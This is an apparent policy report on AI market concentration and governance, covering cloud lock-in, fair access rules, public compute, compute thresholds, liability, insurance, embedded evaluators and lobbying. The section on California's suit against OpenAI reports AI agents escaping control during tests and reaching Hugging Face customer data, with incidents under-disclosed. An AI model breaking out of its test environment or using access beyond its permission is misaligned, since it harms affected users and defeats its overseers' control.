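The CMA investigated Microsoft's business software, including Windows, Office and the Copilot assistant. One concern was that Microsoft's licences make its software more expensive to run on rival clouds. In October 2026 the CMA proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status for this software, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* (2026) reports that possible next steps concern how Microsoft bundles its products and how easily other developers can connect theirs. These steps could determine whether office workers can use a rival AI assistant in Word as easily as Copilot.

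The United States has no equivalent system of duties set in advance, so its authorities mostly have to win a case after the harm has begun. *Too little, too late* (Baer and Wheeler, 2026) argues that this is too slow for technology markets. The Google case supports that view, since the Justice Department sued in 2020 and the judge chose the remedies five years later. But powers to act in advance do not guarantee speed. The British cloud investigation began in October 2023 and had produced only voluntary promises two and a half years later.

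The evidence of lock-in is fairly strong. TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft* reports the CMA's finding that fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year. That figure alone can't show how much the fees matter, because satisfied customers would stay too. If switching stays this rare after the fees fall, the cost of rewriting software was probably the larger obstacle.

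These rules will probably help businesses that use AI more than companies that want to develop it. A bank that can move its data cheaply can choose a cloud with a better or cheaper model. A new frontier developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips, and neither of the two European duties relevant to cloud services prevents a cloud provider from giving scarce chips first to a developer it has invested in.

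### Fair access and separation

Rules can also apply directly to the companies that sell access to models, and Besanson proposes four. Developers would have to give rivals' products the same quality of service as their own products get, disclose how their assistants choose between services, and sell access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, a standard borrowed from patent licensing. They would also have to disclose which customers get a restricted model and how they plan to release it more widely.

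The first rule, equal service, could improve rivals' apps directly and also lead rivals to invest more in them. In Besanson's model, a rival that receives poor service invests less in its app because each improvement wins it fewer customers. Besanson estimates that such rules could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year, but only as an order of magnitude, and the uncertain inputs described earlier make even that doubtful.

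Korinek and Vipra compare such rules with the law on electricity companies, which must charge similar customers the same price for similar service. They also suggest common technical standards for sending requests to models, so that application builders could switch models without rewriting their software. This is among the cheapest measures available and seems unlikely to make anyone less safe, but it would do little when no other company offers a substitute for a model.

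Korinek and Vipra suggest slowing the growth of a research lead by making developers share research results and giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' most capable tools. Both measures would help rivals catch up, including careless ones. Korinek and Vipra add that the safety risks may limit how far governments should go.

Access for independent researchers would give regulators evidence about unequal service and dangerous abilities, though it would not directly reduce anyone's lead. METR could study Anthropic from the inside only with the company's consent and subject to its redactions. The EU's Digital Services Act is one precedent for a legal right to access, because it lets approved researchers demand certain data from the largest online platforms.

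Equal treatment is hard to police because a regulator has to detect violations as small as a half-second delay in an answer. Separating cloud businesses from model businesses would remove the reason for unequal treatment. Narechania and Sitaraman include separation among their antimonopoly tools, but none of the European or British decisions of 2026 requires it.

Separating cloud companies from model developers can raise prices when each faces little competition. Suppose customers would buy 10 − *P* million units of AI service at a price of $*P*, and each unit costs $2 to produce. A monopolist that owned both the cloud and the model would earn most by charging $6, and would sell 4 million units. If two separate monopolists owned them, the cloud company would charge the developer $6 per unit, the developer would charge customers $8, and they would sell only 2 million units. If several clouds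 competed until compute cost the developer $2 per unit, the developer would charge customers $6. Separation therefore works better once cloud customers can switch providers easily, which is a reason to pursue the switching rules first.

### How large is public compute?

Public compute means machines that a government pays for and lends to researchers, public bodies and small companies. It could reduce their dependence on commercial clouds. The table compares some public machines and plans with the 1,743,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used in December 2025. Each chip in the first two machines counts as one H100, and the planned machines are assumed to use chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, each equivalent to about 2.3 H100s.

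| Machine | Chips | H100 equivalents | Share of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | about 5,400 | 0.3% |
| JUPITER, Germany and the EU | about 24,000 | about 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Solstice, US, announced in 2025 | 100,000 | about 230,000 | 13% |
| One planned EU "AI gigafactory" | about 100,000 | about 230,000 | 13% |

The EU has planned up to five AI gigafactories, which together would have about 1.15 million H100 equivalents. That is slightly less than Anthropic alone used in December 2025, and AI developers will have grown much larger by the time the EU finishes building. The EU announced a €20 billion fund for the whole programme, while OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone. Computing time on public machines is also split among hundreds of projects.

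No government programme of this size could keep up with the frontier, but a lot of useful work needs much less compute. University groups could test models, study how they work and train smaller ones. According to Korinek and Vipra, the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, partly because companies had the compute. They think public funding, such as the US National AI Research Resource, could persuade more researchers to stay in universities and teach.

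Public compute would not reduce concentration among chip suppliers. All the machines in the table use, or will probably use, Nvidia chips, so they add to the sales of one of the companies in the supply chain that are hardest to replace. Lovén adds that national programmes have tended to favour a few large domestic suppliers, which can then capture the programmes.

Governments also influence the market as customers. Smaller British cloud companies told the CMA that public procurement was a barrier, and some said that officials did not put contracts out to fair tender. Dividing existing contracts among more suppliers could help these companies without requiring any new machines.

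### Do open weights and public compute need each other?

Lovén argues that open weights and public compute can fail when a government adopts only one of them. If anyone can download a model but only a few companies have enough chips to run or examine it, those companies still decide who can use it. If a public body has the chips but must obtain closed models from a private developer, the body that allocates access becomes a new gatekeeper. He would combine the two policies, for example by requiring a public computing cooperative to offer open-weight models and writing that requirement into its licences and purchasing contracts.

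He also claims that adopting one measure alone can be worse than adopting neither, because companies would adapt to that measure and exploit the absence of the other. For instance, a government might stop worrying about concentration because a powerful model was free to download, without noticing that a few cloud providers had become the only ones able to run it.

This stronger claim has little support. Lovén's article is an opinion piece without data or a formal model, and he proposes developing the theory needed to test it. Open weights clearly help on their own when a model is small enough to run on a few rented chips, because dozens of suppliers rent out such chips. The argument applies better to the largest models and to retraining, which take far more compute. A public body that lends out closed models still controls who can use them, but voters and courts may be able to hold it to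 account in ways they can't with a private company.

An older case supports the weaker claim that one measure may not be enough. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made the Bell telephone company license all its existing patents without charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that innovation based on these patents rose for many years outside the telephone equipment industry, but found no effect inside it, where Bell could still shut competitors out of the market. The free patents did no measurable harm there, which counts against the idea that a partial remedy is worse than none.

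Switzerland has combined public computing with open access to a model on a small scale. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer. Anyone can download its weights and inspect its training data. Apertus shows that public institutions can produce a model without private companies controlling access to it, but it was well behind the most capable models, and few customers would choose it over the leading companies' products.

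The supply of strong open-weight models is also uncertain. Meta released Muse Spark without downloadable weights in 2026, and a public cooperative can't offer a model unless its developer publishes the weights. Governments could pay for open models or require them as a condition of public funding. Forcing a company to publish its best model would be much more drastic, because the company could no longer charge for access or cut off criminals who use the model.

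### Compute as a regulatory lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that concentrated compute also makes AI easier to regulate. Authorities can detect large training runs because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Regulators can also count chips and measure their speed, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

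Sastry and colleagues describe three ways governments can use compute to regulate AI. Governments can learn who is training large models, for example by requiring reports from cloud providers. They can change who gets compute through subsidies or export controls. They can also enforce rules by denying chips to a company that breaks them, or perhaps by building limits into the chips themselves. Sastry and colleagues warn that each of these could invade privacy or concentrate power in the government, and suggest applying the rules only to the largest amounts of compute.

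Governments already use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In the United States, a 2023 presidential order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold in a 2025 law.

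Fixed compute thresholds become outdated as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI has estimated, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. A model trained then with a tenth of the compute in California's threshold could match one that just reaches the threshold today. Later stages of training and long reasoning also add abilities that a count of pre-training compute would miss, and distillation lets a developer reach a given level with even less compute.

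Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why governing compute may still be useful. Better methods let more people reach an existing level of ability, but they also let the companies with the most compute go further. New dangers therefore tend to appear first at a few large developers, and supervising those developers gives everyone else some warning before the same ability spreads. Open-weight models are only about four months behind, so that warning may be short.

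Competition policy and compute regulation can conflict. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, so a reporting rule for those five companies would cover most of it. If competition policy halved their share, the same rule would cover about 36%, and regulators would have to supervise many smaller owners to cover as much compute as before.

The conflict is smaller than this suggests because compute is concentrated at several levels. Breaking up a cloud company would not create another TSMC or ASML, and authorities could still record chips when they leave the factory. Public compute would also add owners, but a government can set conditions on the use of its own machines. Competition in chipmaking itself would most threaten authorities' control over compute, for example if a Chinese manufacturer no longer needed foreign equipment. Export controls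 may even encourage that, since they leave Chinese chipmakers with customers who can't buy Nvidia's best chips.

Export controls have had mixed results. Chinese companies' small recorded share of the world's AI compute suggests that the controls had some effect, but Chinese developers still produce the best open-weight models, and smuggled or rented chips may have helped them. Because the controls work through a few companies, they are easy for a government to use but just as easy to bargain away, and the US government has weakened its own by trading licences for a share of Nvidia's revenue.

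### Opening a frontier model to all rivals

If a government required every frontier developer to sell all its rivals access to its best model on the same terms it gives itself, the effects would depend on details that the phrase "same terms" leaves open.

The first difficulty is price. A developer could charge rivals and its own app the same $1,000 for each task, but the rivals would lose money while the developer would only move it between departments. The government would therefore need to limit the fee. But in Besanson's model, a developer has more reason to give rivals poor service when it earns less from them. If poor service would win the developer's own app $30 million a month but lose $40 million in fees, the developer earns more by treating rivals well. If the government halves the fee, the developer loses only $20 million and poor service becomes profitable, so a limit on fees has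 to come with a rule on quality.

In the earlier example, the developer's research lead grew by 0.2 months each month if it withheld the model and shrank by 0.1 months each month if it sold the model generally. As a rough estimate, a four-month lead would therefore grow to 6.4 months after a year if the developer withheld the model and shrink to 2.8 months if it had to share it.

The risk of misuse depends on how many organisations count as rivals. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious incident each year, through malice or a stolen login. The table assumes that every company able to compete in research is among the 300 the government has vetted.

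| Who has access | Organisations | Lead after a year | Chance of a serious incident in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected partners, as with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 6.4 months | 0.01% |
| Vetted rivals | 300 | 2.8 months | 0.3% |
| All business customers | 300,000 | 2.8 months | 95% |

The numbers are invented, and filters could make incidents much rarer, but the example shows that most of the benefit to competition could come from a few hundred companies while most of the risk comes from everyone else. A rule giving vetted rivals access would have to let the developer refuse a dangerous customer. An independent body would need to check those refusals, or the developer could call every strong competitor dangerous.

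The rule would also need to cover models that are not on sale. Otherwise a developer could keep its best model internal and have no duty to share it with rivals. People at Anthropic and OpenAI were already debating whether to keep models internal for safety reasons. A duty to share every internal model would be worse, because it could force a company to release a system it had good reason to hold back. A sensible compromise might be to require sharing only after a model has passed agreed safety tests.

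Sharing also reduces the return on developing the model. Suppose the research costs $8 billion and exclusive use would bring in $12 billion above running costs. The developer still invests if shared use would bring in $9 billion, but not if the fee is so low that shared use would bring in only $7 billion. Rivals may invest less as well, because renting the leader's model is cheaper than training their own. *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012) found this pattern in European telecommunications, where rules that gave rivals access to existing networks reduced investment by both established companies and newcomers. The study covered more than 70 operators in 20 countries.

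People who think the AI race is too fast may welcome lower investment. A duty to share reduces the prize for winning, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller prize makes every team more careful. But those who expect AI to cure diseases would see the slowdown as a harm.

A short period of exclusive use, like a short patent, could preserve some of the reward. At the rates used above, the lead stays the same if the developer has exclusive use for a third of the time. A company that finishes a new model every six months would get two months per model, which it could also use for safety tests.

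## Changing developers' incentives and limiting their political influence

A developer with two months' exclusive use of a new model will use that time to work on safety only if it stands to lose something by being careless. Liability, insurance, binding rules and outside inspection can all increase what it stands to lose. These measures depend on lawmakers, courts and regulators, whom AI companies try to influence, so limiting the companies' political influence also matters for safety.

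### Liability and the limits of a company's assets

Liability can fail to make a developer take precautions that would benefit society, because the developer cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a precaution costs $1.5 billion and cuts the chance of a disaster in the coming year from 2% to 1%. The developer has $100 billion in assets, and a court would make it pay for as much of the damage as it could.

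| Damage from the disaster | Expected harm the precaution avoids | Developer's expected saving | Worth $1.5 billion to society? | Worth it to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | No | No |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | Yes | No |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | Yes | No |

This precaution never saves the developer more than $1 billion, so the developer would refuse it however bad the disaster. One expert on Saeri and colleagues' panel said that, in the extreme case, a company whose AI caused human extinction would never face a claim.

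In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes adding punitive damages when a small accident could have been a disaster. Suppose one type of $10 million accident is 1,000 times as likely as a $1 trillion disaster with the same cause, and the developer could not pay $900 billion of the larger bill. A court would add a thousandth of that unpaid amount, $900 million, to the damages for each small accident. Over many accidents, the developer would pay for the full expected harm in amounts it could afford. But a jury would have to guess how much more likely the small accident is, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the actual harm, which here means at most $90 million.

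If developers had to insure against $300 billion in damage, a fair premium would be $6 billion at a 2% risk and $3 billion at 1%. The $1.5 billion precaution would then save the developer $3 billion in premiums, provided the insurer could check that the developer had taken it.

Insurers might refuse to sell AI developers catastrophe insurance. The broker Aon estimated the capital of all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, at a little over $700 billion in 2025, and that money also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. American nuclear operators must carry $500 million of private cover for each site and share the cost of a larger accident, but the whole scheme would pay only about $16 billion. Requiring the same cover for every model, regardless of its danger, would also shut out small companies that build harmless ones. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law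 on frontier developers requires catastrophe insurance.

Liability does little about unemployment or concentrated power. For example, a clerk who loses a job because another company's software is cheaper has no one to sue.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California is testing how far existing law reaches. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, a cost that economists would call an externality.

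California claims that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. As Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta says the company's actions could endanger critical infrastructure. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

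He also wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted the 80 incidents as 80 violations, the defendants would owe $400,000 together, which would not change the behaviour of a company with more than $13 billion in annual revenue. If it counted every misleading message to a customer as a violation, the total could be huge. California courts counted violations roughly that way in a case about pelvic implants, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million.

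Court orders may matter more than the penalties. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets, but a similar escape could do much more harm at a hospital or power company. An order to isolate and monitor tests would address that risk before any harm occurred.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak legal defence but a reasonable point about incentives, because a developer would lose less from a precedent that binds every developer than from an order that binds it alone. The suit could also backfire. If safety promises become evidence of deception, developers may promise less and look less hard for incidents they would later have to admit.

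Other suits involve more familiar kinds of harm. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes claims, including wrongful death, on behalf of people who used OpenAI's chatbot. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* considers the two product-liability counts the most consequential of the ten. If a court treats ChatGPT as a defective product, Florida may not have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

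### Binding duties and tolerable risk

A safety rule can require precautions before any harm occurs, regardless of the developer's assets. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

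California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue and a model above the law's compute threshold to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain dangerous incidents. This makes the framework enforceable, but developers still write it themselves and can weaken it if they publish their reasons. A loss of control is reportable if it causes death or injury, so many of OpenAI's 80 incidents may not have qualified. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours.

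At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would have about $68 billion in annual revenue, so the EU could fine it about $2 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than ten minutes of that revenue.

Developers can also fight disclosure requirements in court. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI challenged another California law, which makes developers disclose information about their training data, arguing that the law destroys trade secrets.

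None of these laws sets a maximum tolerable probability of disaster. Saeri and colleagues argue that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. They cite two American guidelines on dam safety, including one from the US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many of the country's largest dams. The table also includes a benchmark that American nuclear regulators use.

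| Estimate or benchmark | Applies to | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's reference level for catastrophe | One category of AI risk, worldwide | about 2.1% | 10% |
| Bureau of Reclamation guideline for failure | One dam | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| US benchmark for damage to a reactor core | One reactor | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The panel's level is 200 times the others, but the comparison is loose. The panel judged the risk from all the AI in the world, while the dam guideline covers a single dam. If 1,000 dams each just met the guideline and failed independently, the chance of at least one failure in five years would be 39%. Engineers can also estimate a dam's risk from its materials, past floods and the record of other dams, while the panel relied on judgement. The panel also counted purely financial losses. The case for repairs grows stronger above the dam guideline, but the guideline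 is not a legal maximum.

The comparison is too favorable to AI in one respect, because the Bureau of Reclamation expects a lower probability of failure for dams that could kill more people. Its guideline is one expected death per thousand years. For a dam whose failure would kill a million people, that implies a failure probability of one in a billion per year.

A regulator could set a similar limit for each AI developer, but could hardly check compliance by counting accidents. To show with 95% confidence that the annual risk is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 accident-free years of comparable operation. Until researchers can predict how AI systems fail, rules that require particular tests, isolation and monitoring will be easier to enforce than a numerical limit.

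### Inspectors inside the companies

Outside evaluators could tell regulators and rivals whether a developer is as careful as it says. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It says evaluators should hold no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators have this access and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

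Anthropic can still remove confidential information. For its November assessment of research speed, METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended heavily on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

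Before the Anthropic arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

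Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the plan to bank supervision, in which officials work inside large banks. The main difference is that bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot send them away. Even those powers don't guarantee results. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

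An experiment in India suggests a better way to choose inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories in Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. A regulator could similarly charge all frontier developers a fee and choose their evaluators. But evaluating AI is harder than measuring pollution, and few people are qualified to do it, so the regulator might end up choosing the same specialists the developers would have.

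### Agreements between rivals

Rivals could also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage by agreeing on common precautions. One of the panel's experts proposed a mutual insurer, which would give them a reason to monitor one another. In a pool of five equal members, a $10 billion claim costs each member $2 billion, so four careful companies would pay $8 billion for the fifth's mistake. Members would therefore want to inspect one another and charge riskier companies more. Without those inspections and higher charges, the pool would make carelessness cheaper, because the company at fault would pay only $2 billion of the claim.

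American nuclear operators own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and takes the ratings of the industry's inspection body into account. AI developers would find a similar arrangement harder, since an inspector from a rival company could learn trade secrets. A pool of five companies that use similar methods might also face several large claims at once.

Whether such agreements break antitrust law depends on what they restrict. Companies can usually share information about accidents or write a common testing standard, as long as they leave prices and output alone and do not use the standard to shut out competitors. An agreement to delay new models looks much more like an illegal limit on output, and good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected American engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the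 public because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

Safety standards that AI developers agree on among themselves warrant suspicion, because developers could use them to protect one another from pressure to do more. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar arrangement, in which they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust fumes better than the law required.

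Companies that want to slow down together can ask the US Justice Department in advance for its view under antitrust law, or ask Congress for an exemption. Antitrust law generally allows them to lobby for a public rule that binds everyone. Such a rule can also cover developers who would never join a voluntary agreement.

Saeri and colleagues note that most current laws apply within countries, although cyberattacks, disinformation and races between developers cross borders. The EU can regulate an American or Chinese company that sells a model in Europe, but not one that uses its model only at home. Suppose a country's developers are four months ahead of a foreign rival when a safety rule halts their work. After a three-month halt they are still a month ahead, but after six months they are two months behind. A government that fears falling behind will avoid long delays unless the other country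 accepts one too.

### Limits on political influence

Lobbying can weaken the tools described so far, even though they are meant to withstand it. A single federal ban on state AI laws could remove the duties that both California and New York impose on developers. In *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), the California Attorney General's Office reports that 36 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress not to pass such a ban. State officials thus counter the industry's influence, and they have their own interest in keeping their powers.

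Better disclosure would make influence easier to trace. American lobbyists report their spending, the issues they lobbied on and the agencies they contacted, but not which officials they met or what they asked for. Canada requires lobbyists to name the senior officials they contacted. A stricter law would also make companies publish the changes they request, though disclosure alone would not stop a company that doesn't mind the publicity.

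Campaign spending is harder to limit in the United States, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution protects independent political spending by companies. In 2024 voters in Maine approved a $5,000 limit on donations to super PACs, but a federal judge blocked it the next year. Cities and states can give candidates public money instead. Seattle sends residents vouchers to donate to candidates, which makes candidates less dependent on rich donors but does not stop super PACs from spending money to defeat them.

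Limits on moving between government and industry target personal connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator earned 24% less once that senator left office. Their expertise had not changed, so clients had evidently been paying for access. American law already makes many senior officials wait a year before they lobby their former agency. A longer wait would weaken these connections further, but it might deter AI researchers from taking government jobs, which already pay much less than industry.

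Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire people able to test frontier models and so depend less on companies' advice. These staff can still leave for the companies whose models they tested, so better pay and a waiting period before such moves would work best together.

### Workers and the distribution of gains

Labour protections can require employers to consult staff before automating, give notice of dismissals, and pay for retraining. One expert on Saeri and colleagues' panel argued that these duties belong to employers, not AI developers, just as solar panel makers do not owe coal miners a living. That makes sense for dismissals, but a few developers could still collect much of the income that used to go to wages.

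Seats on company boards would give workers a say in how employers use AI. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) examines a German reform that ended workers' right to board seats in some new companies. It finds that the seats did not reduce investment and may have raised it, but had little effect on wages. Employers' fear that such seats deter investors therefore looks exaggerated, as does the hope that they would win workers a much larger share of the gains.

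Governments could share the gains more directly through taxes or public shareholdings. If AI companies made $1 trillion a year in taxable profit in the United States and the government took an extra 20%, it could pay each of about 340 million residents roughly $590 a year. That would help a poor family but would not replace a salary. The tax would raise more if AI replaced much of the workforce, but by then workers might have less power to demand it. This is a reason to pass the law early, with payments that rise automatically with AI profits. Companies would object that the tax drives investment abroad, and a country acting alone would have to take that objection seriously.

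### What experts want and what they expect

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists about AI policy in two rounds between April and June 2024. In the first round, 22 of them rated how desirable and how likely several developments were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Development | Desirability | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global governance by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 |
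| Citizen panels or similar bodies in the EU | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| Public infrastructure and open-source systems at the core of EU policy | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| Severe safety restrictions on larger models | 3.33 | 2.68 |

The two most desired policies were rated less likely than a strong AI Office, which was less desired. Ojanen and colleagues call this a gap between desirability and probability. They suggest that belief in an AI race contributes to it, because good policies seem to mean losing the race. Restrictions on larger models don't fit the pattern, since they were both the least desired and the least likely policy. A 4 for "desirable" isn't equivalent to a 4 for "likely", so the size of each gap means little.

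In the second round, 80% of respondents opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation. One respondent said developers in the UK had promised early access for testing and then failed to provide it. The panel included only three people from industry across both rounds, which probably raised support for regulation. Its members answered before the EU delayed parts of the AI Act, so they may have been too optimistic about enforcement.

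The specialists rated money and staff for enforcement as most important for keeping the AI Act useful as technology changes, with an average score of 4.44 out of 5. They ranked this above a technology-neutral definition of AI and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. A legislature can fund enforcement in its next budget without waiting for a treaty. But it has to renew the funding every year, and companies that opposed a law can still lobby to cut the budget of the office that enforces it.
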